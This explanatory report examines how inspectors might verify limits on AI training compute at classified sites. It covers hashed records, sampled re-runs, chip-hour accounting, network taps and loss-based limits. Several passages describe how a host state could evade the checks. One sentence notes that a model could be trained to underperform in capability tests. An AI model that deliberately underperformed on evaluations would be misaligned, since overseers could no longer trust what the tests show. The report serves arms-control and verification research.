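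Researchers have since tried to remove the stored secret. R&D World describes an American system called CONFIDANTE, which uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way of showing that a claim is true without revealing any other information. Unlike some earlier systems of this kind, CONFIDANTE doesn't need an instrument loaded in advance with sensitive data, and inspectors can take the measurement themselves in real time. Comparing two objects still cannot show that either is a real warhead. No treaty in force relies on an information barrier to check a warhead.

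### Why both sides distrust the box

The host worries that the device contains a hidden recorder or transmitter, while the inspectors worry that it will show green whatever it measures. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls checking for the first problem certification and checking for the second authentication. The two checks conflict because inspectors would like to open the device after it has measured a real weapon, which is when the host least wants them to.

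Joint design helps because both sides know what the device should contain and what each part does, but it does not show that the finished device follows the design. In the UK-Norway exercise, the host supplied all the equipment in the secret area and its staff took the measurements, much as at Parchin. The inspectors were supposed to have authenticated the equipment beforehand, but the teams only pretended to do this.

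Random selection can replace some of the missing trust. Suppose the two sides have ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one to use and four to take apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of using it and a 40 percent chance of dismantling it. If the host has rigged two, the inspectors have an 11 percent chance of using one and leaving the other intact, and a 67 percent chance of dismantling at least one.

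These odds hold only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged device and nobody can tamper with the chosen one afterwards. The first condition is more likely to be met if the device is simple. The British and Norwegian engineers used standard commercial parts and removable modules, so that inspectors could ask the host to replace them and then examine the originals. But the device grew more complex as the engineers added functions. A device that had to recognise AI training on thousands of chips would probably be more complex still, and therefore harder to check.

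Inspecting spare parts is of limited use for the same reason. After a measurement, the inspectors could in principle examine every module of the UK-Norway device except the one that processed the data. The host had to keep that module because it had handled the secret information, but it was also the best place to hide tampering.

The inspectors can learn more by testing the whole machine on something that is not secret. AVNG has an open mode for this, which displays complete information about unclassified material, according to *AVNG system demonstration*. A rigged machine could still give correct results in open mode and false ones only in secure mode, when the screen is off. *AVNG authentication features* describes another precaution, which is to choose the order of the measurements at random. If inspectors mixed known samples with the secret ones and ran them all in secure mode, a machine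 rigged to show green would have to distinguish the two or risk giving a wrong answer about a known sample.

At a data centre, inspectors could use a small open model as the known sample. They would train it on public data, calculate how many operations the training took, and check that the meter gave the correct result above and below an agreed limit. Repeating the test unannounced would make it harder for the host to prepare.

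Keeping custody of the measuring device would be harder at a data centre than in a warhead laboratory. A nuclear measurement is brief, but a meter on a training run might have to stay in the host's building for months. Inspectors could seal the meter, but some of the seals in the UK-Norway exercise peeled off painted walls. The two governments concluded that such seals might be adequate for short periods but new ideas were needed for longer ones. A host with months and a state's resources could find ways round a seal that had worked for a week.

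### Defining a training run

Governments did not have to negotiate sarin's chemical signature, because it is the same in every country. A training run has no natural boundary, so the parties would have to agree on what counts as one before anyone could build an instrument to detect it.

The closest counterpart to "presence or absence" would be a question such as "Did this hall use more than 10^24 FLOP to train one model between these two dates?" Like the attribute tests in AVNG, it compares a secret quantity with an agreed threshold. Other questions might be easier to answer but less directly related to what the agreement bans.

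| Question | What the parties must fix beforehand | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did this hall use more than X FLOP to train one model? | The chips and dates covered, the operations that count, and when two runs belong to one model | Work on the model in other places |
| Did any chips here train a model during this period? | The difference between training and inference, and the smallest job that counts | Training before or after the period |
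| Were these chips switched off throughout? | The power level that counts as off, and how often meters record it | What other chips were doing |
| Did more than Y bytes a second pass between these groups of chips? | The groups, the links and the period for averaging | Training methods that need less traffic |
| Does a sample of the work match the record of the declared run? | A record the host can no longer alter, and the allowed numerical differences | Work that nobody recorded |

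The first question raises several problems, including what counts as "one model," since developers often start from a model they already have. Suppose a host trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, saves it, and later trains the saved copy with another 6 × 10^23. Neither run exceeds the limit, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^24. The agreement would have to include the compute used to train every earlier model that the finished one was built from, and inspectors would need a way to learn where the starting copy came from.

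The parties would also have to decide which operations count as training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and developers train it on the useful ones. As a rough rule, generating a token takes two operations for each parameter and training on one takes six. If the model generates ten tokens for every token it trains on, training accounts for six of every 26 operations. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that ignored generation would therefore allow a project that used about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Counting generation too would close this gap, but inspectors might have to find out which answers the developers later used for training.

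Even the unit of computation needs a definition, because chips work faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. A host could use 8-bit arithmetic and count each operation as half, or report its figures in whichever format put them under the limit. A fixed conversion rule would prevent this, but engineers would have to revise it when chips began using new formats.

Measurement error is another problem. If the meter is typically off by about 10 percent in either direction, a lawful run at 90 percent of the limit would set off the alarm roughly 13 percent of the time. Negotiators could set the alarm somewhat above the legal limit, which would protect honest hosts but let small violations through. Or they could treat an alarm as grounds for a more revealing test, much as chemical inspectors might ask for open mode after a doubtful match.

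Inspectors must not be free to change the threshold from one question to the next, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal roughly how much compute a run used. If a run used between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, five well-chosen questions would narrow the figure to a range whose top is only about a third higher than its bottom. A host that wanted to keep the figure secret would insist on one threshold and a limit on the number of questions.

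Inspectors might not need an information barrier for chips that are supposed to be idle. In the UK-Norway exercise, inspectors used ordinary detectors to confirm that the other containers held no radioactive material, since an empty container had no secret to protect. The Menzingen experiment also concerned verifying the absence of nuclear weapons. If the host declares a row of chips switched off, a power meter on that row could show its full reading to everyone. The host gives up the use of those chips, but inspectors can use simple equipment to check that they are off.

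The choice of question also determines how much of the ban the check covers. In *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, Thränert and Tucker (2007) consider the main problem in verifying the Convention to be that it bans chemicals by purpose but bases routine inspections on lists. An AI agreement that aimed to prevent dangerous capabilities but measured FLOP would have the same weakness. Better training methods could produce a banned capability within the FLOP limit, and the check would correctly show that the limit had been met.

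The parties would have to update the definition much faster than they update the schedules. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would increase more than twentyfold in 27 months, the time between the Salisbury attack and the new chemical entries. The parties could let a technical body revise the definition between conferences. But a classified host would then face questions it had not accepted when it signed, so it would probably demand a veto like the one hosts now have over data on unlisted chemicals.

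A disputed answer would also be harder to settle than in a nuclear inspection. If the light on a warhead detector shows red, the two sides can measure the warhead again with another device, but they can't measure a training run again after it has finished. The UK-Norway device deleted its data immediately to protect the host. An AI meter that did the same could destroy the only evidence that would clear an innocent host. The chemists' reserve portions offer a better model. The host could store the records behind each answer under a seal that neither side can open alone, and keep them until both have accepted the result.

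## Checking a declared training run without reading it

Chemists can go back to a reserve portion of a sample because the substance still exists. A finished training run leaves mostly the host's own records. Several researchers have proposed ways to test those records while keeping the model, data and code secret. The host would commit to each record when making it, so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors would then pick pieces of the record at random, and a guarded computer would rerun the training they describe and report only whether the results matched. Finally, inspectors would add up the working hours of every chip to check whether the unexplained time was enough for a violation. So far these are designs, supported by calculations and a few small prototypes.

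### Records the host cannot rewrite

During a training run, the operator regularly saves a snapshot, which contains the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to resume training from that point. Operators do this anyway, because a crash could otherwise erase weeks of work. For verification, the host would also record the data processed between snapshots, the chips that processed it, and the code, settings and random numbers used.

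The host then computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single digit of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. Giving the inspectors the hash commits the host to that version of the record. If the host spent all 120 hours before access editing its logs, the edited files would no longer match the hashes.

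The host should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, inspectors could guess a short record, such as a job label, and test the guess against the hash. The host can cover a whole archive with one hash by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one is left. To open one record out of a million, the host reveals that record and about 20 hashes.

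A hash does not show that the original record was true. The host can hash a false record or leave out a job, so inspectors also need to re-run samples of the training and account for every chip.

Re-running training as a check comes from research on "proof of learning", in which a developer logs snapshots and data so that others can repeat parts of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how Shavit adapted it for regulation in 2023. Software built into each chip would save snapshots, compute their hashes and send them to a server that the inspectors trust, and inspectors would later analyse the logs of sampled chips. The survey rates the approach as needing more research and development.

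A prototype shows that the record-keeping works on a small scale. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a training job to a platform, which runs it and issues a signed list of hashes that others can check for tampering. The prototype handles sorting and prediction tasks on tables and images. This is a much easier setting than one where a state that wants to cheat controls thousands of chips.

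### Repeating a sample of the work

A check on one run could go as follows:

1. The host divides the run into segments, each beginning and ending with a snapshot, and gives the inspectors the hashes.
2. The two sides choose some segments at random.
3. The host puts the snapshots, data, code and settings for those segments into a guarded computer.
4. The computer confirms that the files match their hashes.
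5. It repeats the training from the opening snapshot and compares the result with the closing one.
6. It releases a verdict and erases everything else.

As with the information barriers used on warheads, only the agreed answer leaves the room.

Neither side should control the choice of segments. A host that could predict the choice would make only those segments genuine, and inspectors with a free choice could pick the segments most useful to their intelligence services. Instead, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the segments. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

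Comparing the results is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and thousands of chips may not add in the same order twice. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a method for replaying parts of a training run, acknowledges that an honest operator and an honest checker may get slightly different results. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a different hash from a re-run proves nothing.

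Inspectors could accept small differences, but they would need to know how large a difference can arise without cheating, and a host might hide something inside the tolerance. They could instead try to reproduce the rounding exactly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is possible if the host records the type of chip, the exact parameters, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The checking computer could then imitate the original chips even if its own were different. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but nobody has shown it for a frontier training run.

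### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose that a share p of the segments is false and that inspectors check n of them at random. They miss every false segment with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent sure of catching at least one, they need this probability to be no more than 0.05. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 checks without a failure, inspectors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the segments are false. This does not mean that the host is 95 percent likely to be honest. It means that a host with more than 1 percent false segments would have had at least a 95 percent chance of being caught.

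The number of checks does not depend on the size of the site, which makes the rule attractive for very large data centres. But an agreement would limit FLOP, and 1 percent of a large site's work is far more FLOP than 1 percent of a small site's. The table applies the rule to a year's work at two sites from earlier examples, assuming equal-sized segments and full use of the chips all year.

| Clean checks | Largest false share at 95% confidence | 10,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each | 100,000 GB200-class chips |
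|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, 100 checks would be enough at either site. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the smaller site would need about 380 checks a year and the larger one about 9,500.

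For inference, that many checks could take little compute, because a segment can be as short as the calculation of one token. But a training segment involves every chip in the run. If each training step lasts ten seconds, the earlier example of a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips over 29 days has about 250,000 steps. With an hourly snapshot, *OVIG*'s method divides the run into 695 segments of 10,000 chip-hours each.

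To hide 10^24 FLOP of other training in this run, the host would have to falsify about 70 segments, or one in ten. Checking 29 segments would give a 95 percent chance of catching this. But a guarded cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need ten hours to check each segment, or 12 days for all 29. In the 84 hours of a challenge inspection, it could check only eight, and the chance of catching the host would fall to 57 percent.

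If the host saved snapshots more often, say every ten minutes, the same cluster could check 29 segments in about 48 hours, but the host would need more storage. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 terabytes, so the archive would grow from roughly 10 to 58 petabytes, enough to fill about 2,000 large hard drives. A big data centre could afford the drives, but a military host would also have to retain secret files that it might normally delete.

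The rule of 3/n holds only if the records are complete, the segments are chosen at random and the computation is reproducible. If the host kept some jobs out of the records, inspectors could check every segment on the list and find nothing wrong. If a re-run detects a false segment only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks.

A check can also fail when nobody has cheated. If one genuine segment in a thousand fails for technical reasons, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss a real failure as a malfunction, while inspectors who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. One reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of the draft, objected that the rate of false alarms limits what any later investigation could establish. The objection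 is strong, and only long trials on machines known to be running the declared work could answer it.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Inspectors would detect jobs missing from the records by comparing the recorded work with everything the chips could have done, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, let inspectors test the registry, and then show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. The method resembles nuclear accounting, in which a facility lists all its material and inspectors look for losses. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the nuclear agency's tools and rates a hardware inventory for AI as hard to introduce at present, because no international body has the power to demand one.

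A year's account for the site with 10,000 chips might look like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Equivalent in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One declared training run | 6.9 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Inference | 60.0 million | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| Switched off | 15.0 million | None |
| Unexplained | 5.7 million | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 87.6 million | |

The unexplained hours are too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP but enough for eight runs of 10^24. To rule out even one run of 10^24, the host would have to explain all but about 690,000 chip-hours, or 0.8 percent of the year's total. Even after 300 clean checks, up to 1 percent of the inference entry could still be false, which is 600,000 chip-hours and would take up most of that allowance.

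Inspectors could rely on power meters to check the switched-off chips. Cankaya describes another test, which could also clear a machine of hidden files before it starts a declared job. The inspectors fill the machine's memory with random data and request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had reserved some memory for a hidden model could not return the data in time. Testing a group of servers would take tens of minutes for working memory and several hours for disks.

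A dishonest host could also overstate how long its declared jobs take. If its chips can train at 40 percent of their rated speed but it declares 30 percent, a run that needs 22 days appears to need 29. The host gains a week of undeclared computing on 10,000 chips, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and every segment of the declared run still passes when inspectors re-run it. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast the declared job should have run on those machines. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved research problems, along with code and data written to fool a partial re-run. At a weapons laboratory, inspectors would need similar estimates for simulations that have nothing to do with AI.

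### Where the guarded computer would stand

Whoever re-runs a secret job needs the model, the data and the code. Scher and Thiergart propose in their 2024 report that this be done in a mutually trusted data centre. They call such a facility "a tall order" and offer several ways to reduce the need for it. One is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

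In the scheme by Baker and colleagues, small clusters that both sides can guard would do the re-running and analyse data from power sensors and from taps on the links between chips. The strongest version of the taps needs redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues deal most directly with secret sites in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, that a treaty may have to cover this work, and that states will be able to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still think that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. Their scheme combines single-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

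All three designs need computers that both rivals trust. Cankaya doubts that anyone can build them, noting that three decades of nuclear research produced mutually trusted electronics only for very simple tasks. In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts its own computer and watches the other's through a passive optical splitter, which is two glass fibres fused so that light entering one comes out of both. The splitter has no electronics to corrupt, and either side can examine it under a microscope. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya writes that this approach requires trust only in physics and basic cryptography.

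The inspectors would install a network tap on the cable that leaves a group of AI servers. The tap copies all the traffic, including the secret parts, and computes hashes of it. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out, and the host computes the hashes independently to check whether the tap has added anything. The host's equipment then relays the hashes at altered times to remove any message hidden in the timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors' device check that the relay changed nothing else. The host keeps the traffic and a list of what each section of it was.

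Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the host sends the matching traffic to a sealed audit room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three computers, each trusted by a different party, such as the host, the inspectors and a third country. The computers repeat the work separately, and the room releases a verdict only if their results agree. A fast AI chip may do the heavy calculation, but the computer controlling it does not send it the host's claimed result, so a rigged chip cannot copy the expected answer.

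If the host cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the host fails the check. If a re-run gives a different result, or the computers disagree, an investigation follows. Because the inspectors' computer could be programmed to disagree, leaking one bit each time, the two sides would limit the number of disagreements allowed.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
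|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors install | Cameras, possibly secure processors beside the chips | Data taps, power sensors or both | Single-purpose verification hardware | Taps and splitters on cables, and computers in an audit room |
| What they see | The registry of chip activity and results of re-runs | Results of a confidential analysis | Results from a jointly checked data centre | Hashes, optional broad labels and verdicts |
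| What the host must trust | A shared data centre | Jointly vetted devices and small guarded clusters | Jointly checked hardware and a shared data centre | Its own computer, the splitters and the walls of the room |
| Readiness | Most methods need years of research | Many parts unbuilt or untested | A few years of serious effort | Working draft, with some parts on sale and others not yet built |
| Training or inference | Mainly ruling out large training runs | Both | Both | Inference first, training at greater cost |

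The main advantage of Cankaya's design for a classified site is that no secret file has to leave the building. The drawback is that a foreign government's programmable computer handles the model inside the building. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from the audit room could matter, but the room might need only three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

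The design also depends on all data passing through the taps. A host could try to send data by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya thinks engineers could hold such leaks below about a thousand bits a second but not stop them completely. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to monitor who enters and what they touch. The draft does not explain how to install and power the taps securely. It also calls for a hard-wired filter to remove hidden messages from ordinary traffic, but no hard-wired version exists yet.

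Training is the weaker part of the design. For inference, the taps can surround a few hundred chips, because the prompts and answers that pass through the cable are enough to identify the work. In training, the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample the fast links inside it. If a run used several data centres, inspectors would need taps at all of them. A reader commenting on the online version suggested that each hash leaving one site should match a hash arriving at another.

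Secure chips are another option. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing technologies. Attestation lets a chip prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a protected area in the chip where an outsider can verify which code is running. Baker and colleagues think such features could reveal the most about what chips do, but that states might have to replace chips that lack adequate security.

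### Prototypes and costs

Similar devices are already used commercially. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps that sample traffic on the fast links inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of what the data centre cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) contains a schematic design for a tap that two rivals could share. It would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world and record hashes of everything going in and out.

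Cryptographers would like to replace the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs, the method behind CONFIDANTE. These proofs would show that a result came from the committed model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that such proofs were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could run the pass in under half a second.

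Sampling makes that more manageable. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take 67 hours on one chip, so an inspectorate with a few racks could check a model of this size every day. Training is much harder to check, because a single step can involve millions of tokens and a model many times the size. Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has found an efficient way to make them reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

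Other researchers have reduced the computation needed by accepting less certainty. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace full proofs, which can take hundreds of seconds per query, with checks on samples of the calculation. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a way to check inference using about 1 percent of the computation needed to run it, provided at least one checker is honest. Both are meant for customers who want to know that they got the model they paid for. A state would spend heavily on deception, unlike a company that cheats to save money, so these results are better evidence about how much computation checking requires than about how secure it is.

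The tests therefore suggest that inspectors might soon be able to confirm at low cost that sampled inference was genuine, which would account for many of the chip-hours. Most agreements would treat this check as secondary, and inspectors could not yet do the same for the training run that prompted the inspection.

### Compute or capability

A perfect re-run would show how much computation went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could exploit this by developing better training methods on small secret clusters, then using them for a large run on monitored chips within the FLOP limit. One remedy in the paper is for inspectors to review all the training code for new methods, but re-running is meant to spare the host from showing its code to anyone.

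In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity, a measure closer to ability, describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance every time has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

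OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of delayed improvements at once. Whether or not that is right, better methods may account for much of the gain, so a FLOP limit chosen in 2025 could have been out of date by the end of 2026. For that reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute alone.

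A sealed room could in principle measure loss without revealing the model. The host would supply the final snapshot, and its hash would prove the snapshot came from the declared run. The inspectors would supply a text the host had never seen, and the room would report whether the loss was above or below the limit. Companies currently test their models on their own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not the figures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could easily create a shared test.

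They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but a developer could find subtler ones that auditors might detect only by reading the training methods and data. At a classified site, that would bring back the problem the sealed room was supposed to solve.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, these are that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train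 or test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures, with scores from a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

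General capability scores also pose difficulties, because they do not show the sharp acceleration seen in OpenAI's loss figures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. An inspector could not learn the last from a finished model, because it depends on how the laboratory works.

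Compute is still the most practical quantity to check at a classified site, since inspectors can count chips and measure power without knowing what the model is for. A FLOP limit that included reinforcement learning would also cover a stage of training that loss does not measure. Inspectors could add capability tests on the committed model in the sealed room, although Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such tests is at an early stage, and a host might train its model to perform badly in them. Governments would also have to lower the FLOP limit as training methods improved. They would need figures like those OpenAI and Anthropic have just published to judge how far to lower it, and a military laboratory with better methods would have strong reason to keep its own figures secret.

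## What inspectors would learn anyway, and keeping declared training apart from other secret work

Inspectors could count chips and measure power without the host having to show its models, but a rival government would value those counts and readings. They indicate how much computing power a state has, how heavily it uses its machines and how much more it could do in a crisis. This is the most serious objection to managed access at classified AI sites. Scholars have traced many failed arms control talks to the same problem, and American security officials raised it before the Senate approved the Convention. The main reply is to run declared training where inspectors would see no other secrets, but that would be hard to do with the classified computers already in use.

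### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could let its rival inspect until the rival was satisfied. But inspections also help the rival fight. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

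In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides, which is the largest reward a cheater could lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future gains and losses. τ must be higher if the weapon would bring a larger gain or could be obtained sooner.

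Security also sets an upper limit on openness. If the monitoring state learns too much, it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal that needs inspections is therefore possible only if a level of openness below that limit is enough to deter cheating.

The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The host could open up further until cheating was no longer worthwhile. If the model is right, collateral information prevents agreement, so a method that reduces leaks could matter more than one that detects slightly more cheating.

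In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

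The secret may also be a weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. An intelligence agency might likewise not want rivals to know that half its AI chips were broken.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles show how governments can still reach a deal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed access to a single missile factory and a sensor at the exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

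The Iraqi evidence is strong because it includes the leaders' own conversations. But we can't tell from three historical settings how often leaks are decisive. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. When a new leader or social unrest makes a rival's intentions uncertain, a state that expects deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

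### Technologies that are hard to tell apart and used everywhere

The Convention shows that governments sometimes accept inspectors at military sites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) help explain why chemical weapons were a relatively easy case. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspections riskier because an inspector who examines one item may also learn about everything that depends on it or is located near it.

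They assessed 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

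Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand box a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Chemistry was a mixed case: industry uses chemicals widely, which is why companies pressed for rules to protect trade secrets, but chemical weapons belonged to specialised units with narrow missions. An inspector looking for nerve gas was therefore unlikely to learn much about a country's other military capabilities.

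They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their forecast is about limits on military uses of AI, and inspectors could perhaps tell those from civilian uses only by examining the software. A limit on training compute avoids part of this difficulty because it would apply to a military model and a shopping assistant alike. Inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, but they would not need to know the model's purpose.

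The other half of the argument is harder to answer, because the computers used to train a model may also be used to plan operations or process intercepted messages. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so none of their cases closely matches an AI chip. But they think most of the technologies they left out would also count as hard to distinguish and widely used.

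Technologies can move between categories over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the 1970s both sides used satellites for many military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

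Rockets became easier to verify once the Soviet Union physically separated its missiles from its space programme. In the 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites. After the missiles had moved into silos, the United States could tell the two apart and stopped demanding inspections. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use physical separation to make computers easier to verify.

### Daley's feedback loop

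Daley argues that AI will make these problems worsen each other. Daley assumes an agreement that requires China and the United States to declare in advance any training run above a set size and to allow monitoring of it.

A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis might not end this cycle, because an AI system that can find a hidden training run in power records can also find other things in them. The host also has to consider what future systems might extract from data the rival has stored.

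How much proof to require is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected a judgement about how much doubt a government should tolerate. According to Daley, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

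Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The channel that carries the compliance answer should be separable from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on their promise to ignore what they were not sent to find. Designers would state which attacks they expect, then test what leaks when inspectors repeat a question or combine the answers with other sources. They would also limit how long anyone may keep the data.

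Minimal-disclosure research offers some support. Daley cites work that measures and reduces leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that the work does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

The caution is justified because the answers to repeated questions add up. One yes-or-no answer a year reveals at most one bit. A meter that reports every day whether a hall is training a model reveals up to 365 bits a year. Even if each report is correct and properly filtered, together they can show when each training run began, how long it lasted and how soon the next one followed.

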